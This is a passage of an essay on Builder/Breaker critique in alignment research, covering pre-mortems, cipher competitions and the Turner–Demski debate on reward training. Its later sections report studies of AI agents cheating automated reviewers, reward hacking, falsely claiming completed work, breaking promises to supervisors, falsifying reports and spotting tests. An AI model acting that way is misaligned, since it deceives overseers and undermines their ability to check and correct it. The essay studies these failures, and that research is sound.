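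These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schwenk compared the quality of people's judgements with an appointed critic and with no critic. Nemeth studied how much people thought, and whether a sincere critic made them think more than an appointed one. An appointed critic could therefore be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Neither line of research counted the real flaws that critics found.

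Nemeth's participants also couldn't question the dissenter, because the researchers had written his arguments in advance, but a Builder can ask the Breaker for more detail. The Breaker's sincerity should matter less when the Builder can check the Breaker's story. For example, ARC's human simulator is a valid counterexample whether or not the Breaker believes that training would produce it. Sincerity may matter more when the players have to judge how plausible a story is, since a Breaker who doesn't believe it has less reason to defend it well. Langosco's rule against listing far-fetched flaws makes his version of the game somewhat closer to sincere dissent than ARC's.

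### The pre-mortem and its 30 per cent

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why, which is close to what a Breaker does. People who recommend pre-mortems often cite an impressive figure. The Handbook Co.'s *How to stress test a big decision*, for example, says that imagining an event has already happened makes people about 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

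The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, it was the only study the psychologist Gary Klein cited in his 2007 article describing the pre-mortem. A count of reasons doesn't justify the word "correctly". Someone might think of thirteen reasons why a plan could fail instead of ten, but the three extra reasons could all be far-fetched, and the real one could still be missing.

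Collins calls the academic literature on pre-mortems thin. Gandhi (2021) ran one of the larger tests, a pilot and three preregistered studies with 2,345 participants in total. Some people did a pre-mortem about an outcome that mattered to them, while others imagined success, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it made people more likely to blame things they couldn't control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. People who did the pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

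If this carries over to alignment, a researcher who attacks their own training method may blame a careless rival company and overlook a flaw in the method. The game partly guards against this by requiring a specific story and then a repair. But Gandhi's participants were thinking about their own prospects. People may be less defensive about a technical proposal, or more defensive if they've spent a year on it.

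### AI Builders, with experiments as the judge

Since 2025, researchers have also been able to study how well AI systems play these roles. The systems have done well as Builders when their proposals can be tested by experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about half an hour and using the scores to decide what to try next.

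On each safety test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. If it raised a model from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100, it scored 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of several such scores, which is pulled down sharply by a single low score. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4. If a method brought no improvement on one test, its total was zero. This is a little like a Breaker rejecting a method because of a single bad case.

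For all ten problems, the agents' top methods also improved the models on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, the agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from, so the ability to test many ideas may have mattered more than the quality of the first one.

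The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and another copy checked their code for forbidden shortcuts before each run. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description, and rejected the method if the description left out something a reader would need to reproduce it. A later check of all 1,601 methods caught cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The 2.4 per cent covers only the cheating that the check caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

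People chose the ten problems and the tests in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that when a failure has no test, the agents have no measure to improve on. They contrast their task with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind ARC's vault, which they class as hard to supervise. Their results are good evidence that AI systems can repair a known flaw, but much weaker evidence about whether they can find a flaw that nobody has thought of, which is the Breaker's job.

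### When only argument can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why success with experiments may not extend to this kind of work. He sorts research by how people can check it. For some research, they only have to see whether a number improves, such as how often a model lies in a test. Ordinary science needs more judgement, but people can settle many disagreements by making predictions and running another experiment. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and never see the answer.

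Carlsmith's category of conceptual research includes developing and criticising alignment approaches that nobody can yet test, which is almost a description of Builder/Breaker. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, because they disagree about it widely and persistently. If people can't recognise good conceptual research, they will find it hard to train an AI to do it, or to notice when an AI is just telling them what they want to hear. With a human colleague, they at least have some evidence that the person is trying to get the right answer.

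He is not pessimistic overall. He thinks current AIs are decent at philosophy and points out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. He also expects automated experimental research to help by testing ways to supervise AIs on questions that are harder to check.

The game may make the Breaker's claims easier to judge than the Builder's. To accept the human simulator as a counterexample, a judge only has to check one specific story of how the plan could fail, whereas accepting the Builder's claim that a plan is safe requires confidence that no such story exists. People can therefore probably trust an AI's specific objection sooner than its assurance that nothing will go wrong, although they still have to judge whether the objection is plausible.

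In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how an assurance could mislead even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, it might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see that it is being tested.

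This argument is about future research, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite worrying behaviour in existing models. When developers gave the models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

They also worry that copies of one model will make the same mistakes, which matters for choosing a Breaker. If a model overlooks one flaw in five, two independent reviewers with that record would both miss a given flaw one time in 25. Two copies of the model might both miss it one time in five, in which case the second copy would add nothing. Chen and colleagues took this risk when they had one copy of Claude review other copies' code, though they also had experiments to rely on.

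### How well AI systems judge objections

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models on a skill close to the Breaker's. They collected 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as philosophy and the risks of advanced AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Researchers rated how good each argument was, and the test compares a model's ratings with theirs.

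This test makes up 60 per cent of the index. The rest covers decision theory and logical consistency. A model would fail a consistency check if, for example, it gave a 20 per cent chance that an AI will deceive its raters but a 30 per cent chance that the AI will both deceive them and hack the cameras. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. The top model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the human ratings are noisy.

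One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the test largely measures agreement with her. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. People who rated the same argument agreed with one another much more than with the models.

A model that judges objections well could help players decide which ones to take seriously. But the index doesn't measure how many flaws a model would find in a new proposal, or how often it would raise a mistaken objection. A method from Cooper and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. One model writes a new argument against a text, and another rates it after seeing examples of human ratings. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

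### Choosing a Breaker

The best human Breaker is probably someone who has tried to solve the same problem but didn't write the proposal. The contests give some reason to choose a builder, and the exploits against experienced programmers' work are a reason not to rely on the author to find the flaws. Someone who works alone can start with a pre-mortem, which takes little effort and may reduce overconfidence, but should then show the proposal to someone else.

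Choosing a person who already doubts the proposal also seems better than assigning the role at random. De Dreu and Weingart cite a study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began. If everyone in the group likes the proposal, Schwenk's results suggest that an appointed critic is still better than none.

In a group of four, each person could write a proposal for the same problem, then attack whichever of the other three they find least convincing. The objections would mostly be sincere, but a popular proposal might escape attack, so the group would have to appoint a Breaker for any proposal that nobody chose.

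AI systems can add objections with little effort, preferably using a model from a different company than the one whose model helped write the proposal. A person should still check each objection before the Builder changes anything, since more than half of the contestants' bug reports failed even though the contestants had a running program to test. If an objection depends on something researchers can measure now, such as whether a training method makes a small model more deceptive, they should run the experiment.

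## What a broken or surviving proposal establishes

A plausible counterexample refutes the claim that a proposal works in every plausible case, but the proposal might still work in practice. When Christiano rejected training on human approval because the AI might learn to fake its camera footage, he wasn't predicting that the next company to train an AI this way would lose control of it.

He is fairly hopeful about methods that fail his own standard. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told a more pessimistic reader that his greater optimism about new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25 to 50 per cent. More of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" is much more likely than the reader thought to work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

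Another commenter compared alignment to building bridges, where most possible designs would fall down but betting that newly finished bridges will stay up would reliably make money. Someone replied that the bet is safe only because engineers can already sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI. The reply is fair, but it depends on how much engineers know, which a list of ways for a bridge to fall would not show.

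A counterexample also doesn't establish how likely the failure is. Turner questioned whether the two failures in Demski's comparison, between a plan that relies on wireheading and one that relies on its absence, were equally probable. He thought the plan relying on wireheading was doomed in any case. The relative likelihood of the failures makes no difference under the worst-case standard, because either counterexample is enough, but it matters a great deal to a developer who must choose between two imperfect plans.

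A counterexample also doesn't show that the proposal can't be repaired. For example, the breaker found a counterexample to ARC's penalty on computation, but well-chosen training questions might still make the penalty work.

### How much survival is worth

If a proposal survives a round, the players know only that these critics found no flaw in the time they had. The less often such critics miss real flaws, the more this should raise the players' confidence in the proposal.

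Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals, or 5 per cent, are sound. Critics find a flaw in 80 per cent of the unsound proposals and never reject a sound one. After one round, all 50 sound proposals remain, along with 190 of the 950 unsound ones. A surviving proposal therefore has a 50 in 240 chance of being sound, or about 21 per cent. That is about four times the original chance, but the proposal is still probably unsound.

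More rounds quickly raise the chance that a surviving proposal is sound if each critic's misses are independent of the others'. A second critic leaves 38 unsound proposals and a third leaves about eight, which raises the chance to 87 per cent. But if all three have the same blind spots, the second and third catch nothing the first missed, and the chance stays at 21 per cent.

Real critics are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one unsound proposal in ten has a flaw that nobody in the field would recognise, and each critic independently catches eight-ninths of the others. Each critic still catches 80 per cent overall, but extra rounds now help much less:

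| Rounds survived | Independent critics | Identical blind spots | One unsound proposal in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 21% | 32% |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 34% |

If p is the initial chance that a proposal is sound and m is the chance that an unsound one survives every round, the chance that a surviving proposal is sound is p / (p + (1 − p)m). In the last column, m can never fall below 0.1, so even after a thousand rounds this chance would be only about 34 per cent.

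These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often alignment critics catch a flaw. The example also generously assumes that critics never reject a sound proposal. If they rejected half of the sound ones, a single round would leave 25 sound and 190 unsound proposals, and a surviving proposal would have only a 12 per cent chance of being sound. The other 25 sound proposals would be among the rejects, so the rejects are worth revisiting occasionally.

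A Builder who has read the critics' earlier objections will design the next proposal to meet them. This is how the game is supposed to work, but it makes those critics a weaker test of the new proposal. If their success rate at breaking flawed proposals falls from 80 to 40 per cent, surviving one round raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 5 per cent to only about 8. And if the Builder repairs a proposal after three rounds, those rounds haven't tested the repair.

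### Ciphers that survived their critics

Cryptographers have a record of how a large group of proposals fared under attack. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted 69 submissions to a competition for encryption and signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Researchers around the world then tried to break them.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein counted how many of the 69 submissions had failed to provide the required security. By then, 33 (48 per cent) had failed. Of the 48 that nobody had broken by the end of the first round, 12 (25 per cent) failed later. Of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round, 10 (36 per cent) had failed.

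In the first round, which lasted about a year, the critics found 21 of the 33 known failures, or 64 per cent. The true share is lower if some of the remaining schemes also have flaws, and Bernstein warns that actual failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

Surprisingly, the schemes NIST selected did worse than the unbroken schemes as a whole, possibly because researchers concentrate their attacks on schemes still in the running. If so, some of the others may look better only because fewer people are trying to break them.

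Some of these failures were only theoretical, because an attack can take less computation than the designers promised and still take too much to carry out. But a scheme called SIKE failed completely. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind it since 2011, and NIST advanced it to the competition's fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997 that apparently nobody had thought to apply to SIKE.

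Alignment proposals may do worse than these ciphers. The competition defined failure precisely, and anyone could run an attack to see whether it worked. Christiano says that the alignment problem is stated "incredibly" imprecisely, which he considers a big reason to be more sceptical about solving it than about solving other theoretical problems. Researchers haven't agreed on what makes a failure story plausible, or on which facts about the world a method may rely on. Christiano suspects there is a precise problem underneath, but until somebody states it, a Builder can dismiss a valid counterexample and a Breaker can win with a bad one. The critics also come from a much smaller community, so they are more likely to share blind spots.

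A flaw in a training method, though, may do no harm if training never produces the kind of AI that would exploit it, whereas people will deliberately look for the flaw in a cipher. To judge how likely that is, researchers need to know what training tends to produce, a question Turner thinks players neglect.

### Turner's diamond

In his comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Turner imagines an agent that first learns to predict data and imitate people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. The usual objection is that the agent might learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamond.

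Turner conjectures that an agent at this stage would know about training in general, much as someone might from reading about it, but would not have a detailed model of its own training. Its values then depend on which of its concepts the first rewards strengthen. If they strengthen its concept of a diamond, it will soon be getting its rewards by seeking diamonds, and training will have little left to correct. The agent's new values would then "gradient-starve" any part of the network that modelled the training process, meaning that training would no longer develop that part.

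He admits that this argument might fail, but he objects that players treat that possibility as a reason to abandon simple reward training and design an extremely complicated scheme in which modeling its feedback doesn't benefit the AI. The new scheme faces another speculative danger, which they also take as given. He would rather they asked which details of training make an AI model its feedback and which don't.

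For example, suppose that four independent dangers each have a 30 per cent chance of being real, and any one of them would defeat a simple method. The method then has a 24 per cent chance of working, which is too low to rely on. But if two experiments showed that two of the dangers weren't real, its chance would rise to 49 per cent. Players who never ran the experiments would be designing for the case where all four dangers are real, which has less than a one per cent chance. Their design might also work in the easier cases, but it would be more complex than those cases require.

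Turner agrees that players who had to choose a scheme tomorrow should go by the current probabilities. But while research continues, they can try to reduce their uncertainty first. He suggests taking an agent trained by imitation, finding which concepts inside it drive its decisions, and then rewarding it to see how the rewards affect those concepts.

### Demski's replies

Demski asked why the game would be biased against simple methods, since it is a search in which players can return to branches they gave up on. The Builder can also answer the Breaker with Turner's argument about diamonds, or with a test of the disputed assumption.

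He was less willing to act on uncertain probabilities. He thinks AI safety needs very rigorous arguments, mainly because a failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. If the players had to propose a scheme tomorrow, he would ideally have them propose nothing and not build a powerful AGI, just as someone with no training and one day to design a bridge should probably not deliver a design.

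Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he didn't see how to draw confident conclusions about highly capable systems from present ones. He thought that many of Turner's beliefs depended on the assumption that humans, today's AI and future AI all belong to one fairly uniform region of possible minds, which Demski was unwilling to assume.

Turner then imagined a good round. The Breaker suggests that the agent might come to care about reward, and the Builder accepts the possibility but explains why the risk seems low. The Breaker then asks what kind of training algorithm this assumes and raises a more specific worry about it. Turner said this would be productive, and conceded that his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it. He also agreed that his main point was that experiments can settle some of these questions.

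### What they still disagree about

Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for small networks. But before any training, a large enough network might by chance contain both a part that models the training process and a part that would pursue diamonds. If both parts do well in training, something in the training has to favour the part that would pursue diamonds.

Turner replied that each adjustment moves the network in the direction that reduces its errors fastest, which he expects to favour simple features, like the edge detectors that image networks learn. These features then influence what the network learns next. He expects the agent to model its training eventually, and perhaps to deceive people, but "not right away". He also thought Demski's argument proved too much, because the same argument could be made against any training signal, even a perfect one.

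If Demski had good reason to believe that preferring simplicity, by some measure, would rule out AIs that model their own training, he would consider the problem of AIs that hide their real goals basically solved. But he doubts that the obvious measures would work, because the shortest program that fits a large amount of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process.

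They also disagree about agents with more than one goal. Turner thinks it would be fine for an agent to care about both diamonds and reward. Demski thinks that depends on how the agent weighs them. Suppose option A scores one point on the first goal and two on the second, while option B scores two on the first and one on the second. An agent that puts 51 per cent of its weight on the first goal and maximises the weighted score will always choose B, which scores 1.51 to A's 1.49. An agent that struck a bargain between the goals would instead flip a coin, and each goal would get 1.5 points on average. Demski worries that a maximising agent could give up its diamonds entirely if tampering with its reward offered enough points. Turner expects training to produce agents that prefer plans several of their goals support, but Demski isn't convinced.

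### Do trained models exploit their graders?

Experiments since 2025 have tested part of this dispute. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. On one task, o3 eventually did this in every run. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, the task set that included this one, as on another set, HCAST. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software.

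For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that a model could exploit, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, so the model could score well by making up an answer for that task. In another, the model worked in customer service and was supposed to send each customer a link for rating it. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.

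Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the less trained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Forbidding particular exploits or letting a model give up on a task reduced the cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it.

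These results don't show why a model cheats. A model that invents an answer for the empty file may have worked out what the scoring program checks, or may just have a habit of answering everything. Turner argued similarly in 2022 that a model can reliably earn high rewards without having any concept of reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these explanations. Working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, they faced the same difficulty as ARC did with its two reporters. A model that does what the grader wants and one that does what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. They therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader:

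1. They took two copies of a model and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the automatic grader prefers code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. They trained the other copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks. If the first copy used them more often, the model was siding with the grader.

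The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If a well-behaved model learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks, it might assume that users liked them too and use them to please the users.

The researchers first tried this on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which of these each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The original model had already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training hadn't fully changed this.

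They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, although the increase was clear in some tests and the evidence was mixed in others. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership.

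A more serious test used documents about honesty. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set reversed this. Each model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports.

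The documents described situations much like the promise test, so the models may have recalled them more easily there than elsewhere. The documents may also have made the models think more about honesty in general, since even the early version that had learned to expect rewards for finishing the task broke its promise less often than before. But neither effect obviously explains why the late version was so much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader.

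The researchers also compared ordinary models with versions trained to cheat. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Models don't always write down their reasoning about a grader. In tests meant to reveal such behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In August 2026, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face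 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored.

### What this means for Turner and Demski

An AI that models its grader and acts on that model is no longer hypothetical, so a Builder who proposes reward training now needs a specific reason why that training won't produce one.

The o3 results fit part of Turner's account. He expected an agent to model its training eventually but not right away, and the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one. But he also hoped that good values learned early would keep the agent's interest in reward from taking over, and o3's sensitivity to the grader grew during this run. The run wasn't a fair test of that hope, because nobody had first tried to teach o3 a particular value and checked that it had learned it. A fairer test would do both, then continue the reward training and measure whether the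 model started to favor what the grader rewards over that value.

The experiments support his view that researchers can learn a lot from current models. How often models cheat varies with the model, the task and the training, and perhaps with whether they can see how they are being scored. A player who had concluded that reward training doesn't work would have had no reason to look for these differences.

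The experiments don't resolve Demski's doubts about future systems, and they add a new reason for them. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference openly, some models recognised the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. This is partly why the researchers taught the models the false beliefs through training instead. If more capable models become better at spotting tests, it will be harder to learn about them by experiment.

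The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Both kinds follow the grader under supervision, but they might behave very differently without it. The results therefore don't show that o3 would wirehead.

### Experiments after the argument

In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes at best for a persuasive case for a method, not a proof that it is safe. The case would be backed by years of researchers looking for a plausible way for the method to fail and finding none. Even then, experiments could reveal unanticipated failures, though he thinks they would more likely reveal places where the real system doesn't quite match the one on paper. Researchers would then have to check whether each mismatch hid a failure.

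For this reason, he wants theoretical and practical work to go on at the same time, though he prefers to start with theory himself. Experiments might reveal something that changes how researchers think about the whole problem, and he would like to know about it early. They might also reveal facts that make alignment easier, as Turner hopes.

Some experimental results should carry over to future systems. Christiano points out that if a model from 2021 can do a task, later models probably can too. So researchers can already test a Builder's assumption that an AI can predict some of people's preferences well enough. It is much harder to show that future models won't do something. If a present model cheats, that refutes the claim that its training prevents cheating, but a more capable model might still cheat even if the present one behaves well.

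Turner's proposal assumes that the agent won't come to care more about reward than about diamonds. A single clear experiment could show that this assumption is false for a particular kind of training. If many experiments found no problem, researchers would have good reason to take the proposal more seriously, but a more capable agent might still fail in a way that none of those experiments would detect.
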